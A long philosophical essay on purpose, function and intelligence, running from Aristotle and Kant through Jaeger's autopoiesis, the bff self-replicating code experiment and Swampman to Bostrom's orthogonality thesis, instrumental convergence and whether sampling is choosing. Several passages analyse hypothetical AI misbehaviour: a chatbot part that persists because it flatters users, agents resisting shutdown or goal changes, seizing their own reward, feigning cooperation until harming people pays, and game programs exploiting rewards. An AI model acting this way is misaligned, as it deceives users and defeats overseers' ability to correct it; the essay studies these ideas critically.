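- **Intrinsic purpose.** An end the dog has by its own nature, whatever anyone wants from it. The usual candidate is living a healthy dog's life, though many philosophers doubt that anything has a purpose in this sense.

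Function, goal and assigned purpose can differ. When a guide dog smells a sausage in the gutter, its nose is performing its function and the sausage becomes the dog's goal, but its assigned purpose is to keep walking. Charities neuter most guide dogs, so their reproductive organs never do what selection shaped them to do, but the dogs still guide people well. When a dog retires, it loses its assigned purpose but still has goals, such as getting food.

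### Aristotle and Kant

The best-known argument that reason is central to human purpose is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book I, chapter 7. Aristotle asks what a good human life is and reasons roughly as follows.

1. If something has a characteristic work (*ergon*, usually translated "function"), its good lies in doing that work well. A good lyre player plays the lyre well.
2. Human beings have such a work too. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be odd if a human being as such had none.
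3. It can't be feeding and growing, which plants do, or perceiving, which horses and oxen do. That leaves activity guided by reason.
4. So the human good is to exercise reason well, over a complete life.

On this view, using reason well is a large part of what a human life is for, rather than mainly a means to something else.

Step 2 is weak if "function" means a use. Carpenters have a use because other people want tables, and eyes have a use because they serve the animal, but neither fact shows that a whole person serves anything. Defenders answer that *ergon* means a characteristic activity. This makes step 2 easier to accept but step 1 harder, because a creature's characteristic activity might not be good for it. Step 3 is also weak, since humans are also the only animals that cook or play the lottery. Even if the argument works for humans, it doesn't show that intelligence has the same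 place in the life of an octopus.

In the *Physics*, Aristotle also distinguishes natural things from artefacts. He says that if someone buried a wooden bed and it sprouted, it would come up as wood and not as a bed, because the wood has its own way of growing, while the form of the bed came from the carpenter.

Immanuel Kant developed this contrast in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He called an organism a natural purpose because it is in a way both cause and effect of itself. A tree makes its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. In a watch, one wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and no watch replaces its own missing wheels or produces other watches. Kant thought people can't make sense of organisms without treating them *as if* they had purposes, but he did not claim to know that they do.

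In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant argued that the purpose of reason is to produce a good will. If nature's only purpose for us were survival and happiness, he thought, instinct would have served it better. This argument assumes that the organ we have for each purpose is the one best suited to it. Natural selection doesn't guarantee that, because a trait only has to do better than the alternatives that happened to arise.

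### Borrowed purposes

Nahas (2025) notes in *Organisms as Agents* that people have long debated purpose in living things by comparing organisms with artefacts. Jaeger (2023) uses this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* to argue that AI systems are not agents.

Jaeger starts from how a cell makes itself, which biologists call autopoiesis. The cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only because the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell maintains that fluid by moving substances through its membrane, which consists of fats and proteins the cell made earlier. If one of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while, but it doesn't build the parts it depends on.

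For Jaeger, staying alive is therefore the cell's own goal, which nobody gave it. Further goals follow from it, as when a bacterium swims towards food, and none of this takes thought or intention. Someone else supplies a program's instructions, data, computer and objective. The program can sit in storage indefinitely without doing anything to preserve itself.

The argument depends on the premise that a thing has purposes of its own only if its activity keeps it in existence. Today's computers don't build or repair themselves, so on that premise, any purpose they serve comes from somebody else. Jaeger says this would change only if an algorithm could generate its own hardware according to its own goals, which would require new materials and a kind of computer that doesn't separate hardware from software. Jaeger expects that if artificial general intelligence ever appears, it will come out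 of a biology laboratory.

That conclusion depends partly on a definition. Jaeger's list of what general intelligence requires includes setting one's own goals, so anyone who thinks an oracle could be generally intelligent will reject the list before considering the biology. Reproduction also poses a problem for the premise that an organism's primary goal is to keep itself going. Pacific salmon wear themselves out swimming upstream to spawn and then die. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring and relatives, but that explanation relies on natural selection, so self-maintenance can't be the only source of living things' goals.

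Ferraris (2024), in *Intelligence as a human life form*, similarly distinguishes a beaver from a hammer. People made the hammer to meet a need, whereas the beaver was born with no purpose except to live and eventually die. He thinks knowledge is a by-product of a development that wasn't aimed at it, rather than the purpose of the mind, much as noses turned out to be convenient for spectacles.

A reviewer raised two good objections to Ferraris, that evolution might make us tools for spreading genes and that a future AI might come to put its own existence first. Ferraris replies that we can serve external purposes and still have an internal one, whereas a machine is inert until a human intervenes, and any internal purpose we attribute to it "remains a simulation originating from human agency."

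The fact that something was created to serve others doesn't by itself show that its needs or interests are simulated. Charities breed guide dogs, and parents have occasionally conceived a child partly to provide cells for a sick sibling, but nobody thinks the dog's hunger or the child's interests are simulated. Ferraris makes a better point, that a machine never acts to meet its own needs, but this is a claim about current machines and could stop being true.

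The neurologist Antonio Damasio connects reason to the body more directly. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes a patient who, after an operation for a brain tumour, still did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions about work and money. Damasio concluded that people rely on bodily feelings to mark options as good or bad, and that reasoning well therefore depends on the systems that keep the body in a stable state. His evidence is about how human brains make decisions, so it doesn't show that every possible reasoner needs a body to regulate.

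Ma and Narayanan reply to Damasio that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated world, and that a sufficiently hard goal in a digital world might require as much intelligence. That seems a fair answer to the claim that only organisms can be intelligent, but it doesn't address the claim about purpose, because someone would still have to set the digital goal.

The same problem affects attempts to build a machine that finds its own purposes. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) say in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that a language model cannot generate its own direction, and they propose a built-in directive to construct new purposes whenever the old ones run out. By Jaeger's standard, the new purposes would still come indirectly from the designers, who would have supplied the directive.

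### Purpose out of random code

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, thinks purpose arises much more easily. The first chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), published online as Antikythera's *Origins*, describes an experiment called bff, which uses a programming language with only seven instructions.

The researchers fill thousands of tapes with 64 random bytes each. Only seven of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a tape begins with fewer than two working instructions on average. The computer repeatedly picks two tapes, joins them end to end, runs the result as a program that can overwrite itself, and separates them again. For millions of rounds almost nothing happens. Then tapes that copy themselves appear and take over. In one run this happened at about 15 million rounds, and the number of operations per round rose from a couple to thousands.

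Nobody wrote the copying programs or rewarded the tapes for copying. The programs spread because they copy themselves onto other tapes, overwriting what was there. They can form even without random mutations, because scraps of code that happen to produce more code combine into larger programs.

Agüera y Arcas calls the resulting code purposive because an engineer can work out what each part does and because an unlucky change can break it. As he explained to Julien Crockett (2025) in the interview *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, half a rock is still a rock, but half a kidney doesn't work. By this test, computers also have purposes, since they can be broken or buggy.

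The experiment is good evidence that functional organisation can arise without a designer. The test for purpose is less satisfactory, because a thing is broken only relative to some standard, and the standards come from different sources. A laptop is broken if it doesn't do what its owner wants, and a kidney is broken if it doesn't do what kept the animal's ancestors alive. Even a rock can break in this sense if someone was using it as an anchor. So the test covers both assigned purposes and selected functions, and it doesn't show that the laptop has any purpose of its own.

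Long Now (2025) links his view to the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim, "The purpose of a system is what it does." Taken literally, the maxim would undermine the kidney example. A failed kidney lets waste build up in the blood, so that would be its purpose, and the kidney would be succeeding. We can call something broken only if we distinguish what it does from what it is supposed to do.

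Jaeger could accept the whole experiment and still deny that the tapes have ends of their own. He grants that software can imitate self-producing systems, but the tapes don't make the computer they run on or spend energy to keep existing. They do face something like death, though, since a tape that fails to copy itself soon disappears. The disagreement is about how much of what it depends on a thing must produce to have ends of its own. No organism produces everything it depends on. Humans can't make vitamin C, for example, but they make nearly all the rest of themselves, far more than any tape does.

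### Selected functions and Swampman

The most developed account of "supposed to" comes from philosophers including Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. They hold, roughly, that a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise played no part in that, so the function is pumping. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, so we can say it is failing.

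This makes function depend on history, which has odd consequences in a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body disintegrates, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson used the story to argue that Swampman's words would mean nothing, because he never learned them. Other philosophers used it against historical accounts of function. On those accounts, Swampman's heart isn't *for* pumping because he has no ancestors, and if it stopped, he would die without anything having malfunctioned.

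Millikan replies that her theory describes the functions of real organisms and doesn't have to match what people would say about impossible coincidences. Neander adds that biology is full of historical categories. A cow that formed by accident in a swamp wouldn't strictly be a cow, because belonging to a species depends on descent. Similarly, a red patch of skin that looks exactly like sunburn is sunburn only if the sun caused it.

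The reply is reasonable if the question is why hearts exist. But a doctor treating Swampman would ask what his heart contributes to keeping him alive, and the answer is the same as for anyone else. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a function is a contribution of this kind, which requires no history. The self-maintenance view also gives Swampman's heart a function, because his body starts maintaining itself at once.

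Swampman would solve an unfamiliar equation exactly as well as Davidson. If intelligence is an ability, Swampman has it from his first minute, even though on the historical account it has no function. So intelligence doesn't need to have a function, though ours presumably does.

### Did intelligence evolve for survival?

Why intelligence evolved, what it is for now, and what its owner should do are separate questions. People often confuse them when they argue that intelligence is for survival because it evolved by helping our ancestors survive.

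The argument is roughly right about the cause. A human brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its resting energy, so it probably brought some benefit that outweighed the energy it used. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) cites a study in which bird species with relatively large brains had lower death rates. But selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and survival matters only as a means to that. One leading hypothesis is that primate brains grew mainly to manage complicated social lives, in which case much of our intelligence may be for dealing with each other.

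The cause of a trait also doesn't settle what the trait is for now. Feathers probably helped dinosaurs keep warm or show off before any of them flew. The parts of the brain that people use for reading can't have evolved for it, because writing is only about 5,000 years old.

Neither fact determines what anyone should do. People like sugar because a taste for it led their ancestors to ripe fruit, but they have no duty to eat sweets. Likewise, a mathematician who spends forty years studying prime numbers and has no children isn't misusing their brain.

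In August 2026, Klotz disputed the related assumption that general intelligence is an outstandingly successful strategy for a species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million. The animals that survived the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs tended to be small, able to eat many foods, or good at burrowing, and mammals' brains grew mostly afterwards. A 2016 study found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Humans have also invented several ways of wiping themselves out.

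The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair, though. It sets one species against a whole group of related genera, and no single species of horseshoe crab has lasted close to 450 million years. Our own ancestors were also alive 450 million years ago. As Klotz admits, we also notice the simple lineages that lasted and forget the many that didn't. The extinctions are weak evidence too, because no animal alive at the time had general intelligence. The mammal study is better because it compares mammals with other mammals, but people cause much of the danger to large-brained mammals today.

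The modest version of Klotz's thesis still holds. One species over 300,000 years is far too little evidence to show that general intelligence helps lineages last. Even proof that it makes lineages die out sooner wouldn't change its selected function, because a trait can spread by helping individuals have more offspring while making the species more vulnerable to extinction. Klotz also accepts that evolutionary success isn't a guide to what we ought to do, and that understanding may be worth having however long our species lasts.

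### If machines had functions of their own

On the historical account, some code already has selected functions. The copying loop in a bff tape is there because earlier versions copied. Justin Garson and some other philosophers extend the account to learning, which keeps some connections and drops others according to their effects. If training a neural network counts, then the small network that learned to add on a clock face has parts whose function is to combine angles, though no programmer put them there.

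Such functions could differ from what the makers want. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on user ratings, and some part of the network persists through training because it flatters users. Flattery would be that part's function even if the company wanted accuracy. The part would therefore be working properly when the chatbot flattered someone, even though the product was failing.

Self-maintenance would change more. If an AI agent earned money, paid for its own servers and moved to a new one when the old one failed, Ferraris could no longer say that it never acts to meet its own needs, although he could still call those needs a simulation. Jaeger could point out that it doesn't make its own chips. If it did that too, almost the only reason left to call its purposes borrowed would be that someone else started it, and the guide dog example shows that this does little to settle whether its purposes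 are its own.

Something can have a function without having a goal. Eyelashes keep dust out of the eye without tracking it. A bff tape copies itself without checking whether the copy is correct, so it fails Rosenblueth and colleagues' feedback test. The self-funding agent would have a goal, since it would detect an unpaid bill and respond to it.

An agent can also pursue a goal without endorsing it, that is, without considering it and accepting it as worth pursuing. A smoker who is trying to quit may walk a mile in the rain for cigarettes while wishing they didn't want them. The selected function of sexual desire is reproduction, but people who use contraception easily keep the desire while rejecting the function. To endorse its own survival, the self-funding agent would have to be able to ask whether to carry on, and the answer would have to affect what it did. Its history can't show this.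 If developers kept copying whichever agents were hardest to switch off, later ones would probably be even harder to switch off, whether or not any of them endorsed its own survival.

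## Final ends: does greater intelligence lead to particular goals?

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to examine the goals that selection or its makers gave it and replace them with better ones. They find it hard to believe that a machine far cleverer than any human would devote itself to making paperclips.

They doubt that paperclips could be its final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is only a step towards something else. If someone takes a bus to visit their mother, catching the bus is an instrumental goal, and they would happily take a taxi instead.

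### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after axes at right angles on a graph. A superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds humans at almost everything, might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi. Even an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring, whereas a machine need not care about any of them.

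Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could change itself. Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, objects that these exceptions are large, because innumerable goals are too complicated for a given agent or would undermine any agent that had them. That is true, but limits on what a simple agent can want don't make an intelligent one more likely to want something good.

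Much of the thesis follows from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Skill at navigation doesn't include a choice of destination, so an excellent navigator may be heading for a hospital or a bank robbery. Under this definition, the paperclip maker isn't unintelligent just because its goal seems stupid.

The definition doesn't establish the whole thesis, because two properties can have separate definitions and still be impossible to combine. For example, no animal could be as heavy as an elephant and also fly by flapping its wings. Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an opponent of the thesis would have to show that a system can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals.

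### Hume on reason and desire

The thesis resembles Hume's argument in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what he owes, but the total affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debts. We learn by reasoning what causes what, but if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, knowing the connection won't move us. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", by which he meant desires and emotions in general.

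Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit they wrongly believe tastes good, or it may lead the person to choose means that won't work. Without such a mistake, he thought, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger isn't contrary to reason. In his view, people believe otherwise partly because calm desires, such as kindness to children, involve so little feeling that we mistake them for conclusions of reason.

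If Hume is right, greater intelligence could still change an agent's behaviour a great deal, because many desires depend on false beliefs. But it couldn't give a final goal to an agent that had none. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate us by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

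### Armstrong's argument from what could exist

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis about which agents could exist and which we could build, without taking a view on what morality is. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent.

He begins with agents that are possible only in theory. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, maximises whatever reward it gets, so someone could reward it for any outcome they could measure. This shows that great intelligence is compatible with a bizarre goal. The example supports that conclusion more directly when the goal is reward than when it is an outcome, because an AIXI rewarded for making paperclips would no longer need to make them if it could seize control of its own reward.

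AIXI can't exist, so Armstrong next considers agents that could. He imagines a being with unlimited resources that wants some goal G and tries to design an efficient real-world agent with the same goal. If no such agent is possible, this being must fail, and so must evolution and a human society that works on the problem for a million years. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary but acknowledges that they all follow from the claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist. The list therefore shows how much a critic has to deny but adds little independent evidence. His most persuasive example treats a society as the agent, since a rich society that really wanted to fill warehouses with paperclips could surely do it.

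The third step starts from the range of human goals, which runs from sainthood to serial murder. Anyone who can build a human-level AI can presumably give it a wide range of goals too. To extend the range, Armstrong points out that people with a gun to their head will file papers or push buttons as well as they can, without becoming any less intelligent. A designer could combine the gunman and the hostage in one program, where a simple part would measure progress towards any chosen goal and punish or erase a cleverer part, which wanted to survive, if it fell short. This shows that a mind with ordinary goals could serve a very strange one. It is less clear that the strange goal would be final, since the cleverer part might still care only about surviving. Armstrong expects that if this part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own.

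Finally, Armstrong considers AI far beyond human level. Someone might accept everything so far but hold that any superintelligence we designed would end up with one of a few goals. Designers who wanted a different goal would then fail, even if they knew about the problem and tried hard to prevent it. Armstrong quotes a commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

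Armstrong also argues that if we could build a superintelligent oracle, we could attach it to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the best one for its goal. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. This argument is strong if the oracle answers everyone honestly, but an oracle with its own goals might refuse to answer or mislead. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents we could build but don't prove it.

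### Possible or likely?

A combination of traits can be possible but rare. An adult two metres tall can weigh 50 kilograms, but tall people usually weigh more than short ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people often take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", a much stronger claim than the arguments support.

There are some reasons to expect a correlation between intelligence and goals. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning about the world and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore considers a complete separation of the two highly unrealistic. This is plausible for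 animals, but the values don't have to be kind ones, since a leopard, for example, learns what it needs to catch antelopes.

Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward and a system learns to maximise it. The same methods work with many different rewards, including silly ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle indefinitely, collecting points, instead of playing as their designers intended. But these programs needed only a narrow set of skills. Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have. Rewarding a system only for counting sand, for example, probably wouldn't teach it any law.

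### Future Tuesdays

Many philosophers think Hume left out an important part of reason, which is working out what is worth wanting. Parfit (2001) held that facts give us reasons, whether or not we know about them. If you wrongly believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational for you to jump into the canal, but you have no reason to. If there are also facts about which ends are worth pursuing, a mind that was excellent at discovering facts should discover these too. If it never did, its intelligence would have a gap, like that of a mathematician who couldn't tell whether a proof was valid.

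Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares what he will feel on a *future* Tuesday. On Monday he would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about the agony as much as anyone would. He knows all this in advance and isn't confused about the calendar, so his preference passes both of Hume's tests.

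The man's preference still seems crazy. *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post, explains that it arbitrarily treats like cases differently. Recognising which differences matter is a large part of ordinary intelligence. We would think badly of a physicist who believed, for no reason, that gravity worked differently on Tuesdays, and the man seems to make a similar mistake about pain.

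The philosopher Sharon Street has defended him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her argument that he might become detached every Tuesday, like a monk walking on hot coals, so that pain didn't make him suffer. It would then be sensible to have the operation on Tuesday. The post replies that this changes the example. Suppose he had to choose whether a machine would make him suffer moderately on Wednesday, or intensely on Tuesday while believing it was Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as ever.

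That reply is convincing, but Bostrom can accept it. The man could be superb at predicting and planning, and could find the best surgeon who works on Tuesdays. He might not be fully rational, but he would still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

### Ends that reason supplies

Kant, in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, argued that reason can supply ends as well as means. An end that comes from reason alone must hold for every rational being, while ends that come from desires have only relative worth, because they matter only to those who have the desires. Kant thought rational beings themselves were ends that hold for every rational being. He argued that each rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, and that all do so on the same grounds, so this worth belongs to rational nature in general. He concluded that we must never treat a person merely as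 a means.

On this view, a superintelligence that turned people into paperclips would be reasoning badly. Like the man with his Tuesdays, it would treat similar cases differently, by valuing its own existence but not ours.

The paperclip maker could avoid the contradiction by denying that its own existence is an end in itself. It might value itself only as a means of making paperclips and melt itself down to make the last few. Kant might answer that such a thing isn't a rational being, but then "rational" would mean much more than being good at predicting and planning.

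### Knowing what is right and doing it

Even an agent that knew the moral truth might not act on it. Dung points out that a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to do what they recommended. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with intelligence improving moral reasoning, because it separates intelligence only from final goals.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) lists three claims that would have to be true for intelligence to guarantee moral behaviour: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. All three are controversial. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths.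 About 41 percent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, roughly the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it.

Internalism may not help much anyway. Internalists usually accept that someone could talk expertly about morality without being motivated to act morally. They deny only that such a person is making sincere moral judgements. Dung argues that if a superintelligence said killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude that it hadn't meant what it said.

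A Kantian could respond that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgements is missing something and so isn't fully intelligent. People can define intelligence that way, which would make the orthogonality thesis false by definition, but the machine would be just as good at making paperclips. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are objective, a future AI that is "a genuine moral agent" will follow them, whatever its designers want. The main difficulty is that condition, since great intelligence may not be enough to make something a moral agent.

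### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

People who warn about AI often use the orthogonality thesis as a premise. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this (Michael Cannon is not the Cannon quoted earlier):

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
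3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence of the kind people have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal.

Müller and Cannon argue that using either meaning throughout makes one of the premises doubtful. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, as people do, which casts doubt on the second premise. If intelligence is purely instrumental, the first premise becomes doubtful. To become dangerous, a chess engine would have to consider things outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that more computing power would help. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think this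 broadly couldn't also consider whether winning is worth it. They imagine a super-powered Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but can't think that some things matter more than Go. This limit seems arbitrary to them.

When Cannon presented the paper on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, several commenters replied that no thought has to be off limits to the Go program. It could consider whether killing is wrong, and even conclude that it is, without caring. One of them firmly believed in objective moral truths, so the reply doesn't depend on rejecting them.

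Häggström adds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and explains why reflection would rarely change a final goal. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, an agent needs a standard. Its only standard so far is the number of paperclips, and switching goals would normally produce fewer of them. If it switched anyway because ecosystems were worthier, making paperclips was never its final goal. Häggström admits that this argument is a little circular, since it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal.

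This explanation works well for an agent with one settled goal that governs everything it does. People aren't like that, and the experiments on coherence suggest that language models may not be either. An agent with vague or conflicting goals might change a lot when it reflected on them, though not necessarily for the better. One LessWrong commenter imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent, and neither changes sides, because their loyalties came from history rather than logic.

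So Müller and Cannon have found a gap in the argument. To fill it, a defender has to add the premise that general intelligence, including the ability to reflect, doesn't reliably lead to good goals. Müller and Cannon haven't shown that this premise is false, and the defender doesn't need to be certain of it, because the conclusion is only that there is a risk.

### Different goals, similar behaviour

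Bostrom combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same instrumental ones. A machine that calculates pi and one that counts sand would both do better if they kept running, acquired more computers and stopped people from changing their goals. Even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might use enormous resources checking that there were really 32, if doing so didn't set back that goal.

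The two machines might seem to share a drive to survive, or even to show that survival is the intrinsic purpose of every intelligent being. To find out, an observer would have to separate survival from the final goal. Suppose someone offered to delete the pi machine and run a faster program with the same goal. The machine should accept if it cared only about pi, but refuse if it valued its own survival.

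Convergence also has exceptions, because what is useful depends on the situation. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then no longer needs its intelligence and digests part of its own brain.

An agent may even have a reason to give up its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will create and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the paperclip maker obeys, but will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across if it refuses. Obeying produces the most paperclips, so the paperclip maker changes its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases that depend on the agent's environment as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis,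 which says that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't refute the weaker version, which requires only that each combination of goal and intelligence be possible in some environment.

Good behaviour can be misleading in the same way. Bostrom warns that an AI whose goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with people as long as this helped, and stop as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. Similarly, an employee who wants a promotion and one who loves the work may both stay late every night, and their motives are easier to tell apart after they are promoted.

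## Choice: what kinds there are and which of them intelligence needs

Müller and Cannon count reflecting on one's goals as part of general intelligence, which would make a kind of choosing part of it too. Etymology can't settle whether intelligence requires choice, although it seems to suggest a link. Dictionaries usually trace "intelligence" to the Latin *inter* (between) and *legere* (to choose, gather or read), but a word's origin doesn't determine the nature of what it names. "Muscle", for example, comes from the Latin for "little mouse".

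People use "choice" for at least four things:

- Selecting by a rule. There are several options and a procedure picks one, as when a machine sends an egg to the medium tray rather than the large one.
- Weighing reasons. The chooser takes account of what speaks for and against each option, and would select differently if those things changed.
- Choosing ends. The chooser settles what to pursue for its own sake, as well as how to pursue it.
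- Being able to have done otherwise. The chooser did one thing, but another was really open to it.

A chess engine selects moves by a rule. It scores positions, often by adding up factors such as material and king safety, and plays the move that leads to the best score. This is a kind of weighing, but only of the factors included in the scoring. The engine cannot take into account, for example, that its opponent is a six-year-old who will cry if he loses again.

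An AI agent planning a trip can respond to considerations nobody listed. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the agent notices that this flight lands after the last train and suggests a slightly more expensive one. If it switches back after learning that a friend will pick the traveller up by car, that is good evidence that it suggested the other flight because of the train. The traveller still set the goal. A lawyer who retrains as a nurse may compare salaries, but she may also ask whether salary should matter so much to her.

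| Case | Selects by a rule? | Weighs reasons? | Chooses its ends? | Could have done otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Only from a fixed list | No | Disputed |
| Language model sampling its next word | Yes, with a random number | Not in the draw itself | No | Yes, with a different random number |
| AI agent planning a trip | Yes | Apparently | No, only steps towards them | Disputed |
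| Lawyer becoming a nurse | Partly | Yes | Yes, up to a point | Disputed |

### Why a random draw isn't a choice

The last step in producing a word looks like choosing, because several words are possible and one comes out. Suppose a model has read "For dinner I would like some" and gives "soup" a probability of 60 percent, "rice" 30 and "fish" 10. The software can sharpen or flatten these probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$:

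$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and close to zero the answer is almost always "soup". The software then draws a random number. At 0.5, it picks "soup" if the number falls in the first 78 percent of the range. The draw makes other outcomes possible, as a roulette wheel does, but it doesn't weigh the options, because nothing about soup affects where the number falls.

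In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues on these grounds that randomness makes a model unpredictable without giving it authorship of what it writes. He extends the point to reasoning models, which may generate several solutions and keep the most common or most consistent one.

He is right about the draw, but setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness and leaves most of the model's abilities in place. So if a model weighs reasons at all, it does so while calculating the probabilities or over several pages of reasoning. Keshet replies that this is only statistical pattern-matching. That describes how the process works, but a person's weighing consists of neurons firing, which doesn't sound like weighing either. Changing the facts about the train is a better test of whether a model weighs reasons than either description.

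### Deciding, choosing and wanting to want

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, drew a related distinction between deciding and choosing in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. For him, deciding is calculation, which a computer can in principle be programmed to do. Choosing takes judgement, which can compare things that have no common unit. A daughter is deciding when she works out whether she can afford a care home for her father, and choosing when she asks whether to send him there.

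Language models make the line between deciding and choosing harder to draw, because a model can sensibly discuss how to weigh a father's loneliness against a daughter's career, though nobody wrote a rule for comparing them. Weizenbaum could answer that the model is still only calculating, but then he would need to explain why the physical processes underlying human judgement don't make it mere deciding too. His more important moral claim was that people shouldn't hand certain tasks, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, to computers even if computers could do them, and this doesn't depend on where the line falls.

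In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished choosers by whether they care which of their desires moves them. He pointed out that people have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. He contrasted an unwilling drug addict, who likewise wishes not to want the drug, with an addict who has the craving but doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt called the second addict a wanton, and put animals and very young children in the same group.

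Frankfurt added that a wanton may be very good at reasoning about how to get what he wants. On this account, caring about one's own desires is part of being a person but isn't required for intelligence. Bostrom's paperclip maker could be a wanton. It could also have a strong desire to keep wanting paperclips, since that would lead to more of them, so having a desire about a desire doesn't always mean that an agent has questioned what it wants.

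### Choice without a break in causation

Compatibilists think people could have free will even if everything that happens, including in brains, follows from what happened before. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) reports that almost 60 percent of professional philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and goals when that helps to predict it, was one of the best known. He thought the free will worth having was an evolved ability to act flexibly in a complicated world, and that it didn't require people to break the laws of nature or to have controlled everything that shaped their character.

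Compatibilists disagree about whether a free agent must have been able to do otherwise. When the authorities told Martin Luther to take back his criticism of the Church, he is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." In some of his writings, Dennett took this at face value and still called Luther's refusal a free act, because Luther was its author. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

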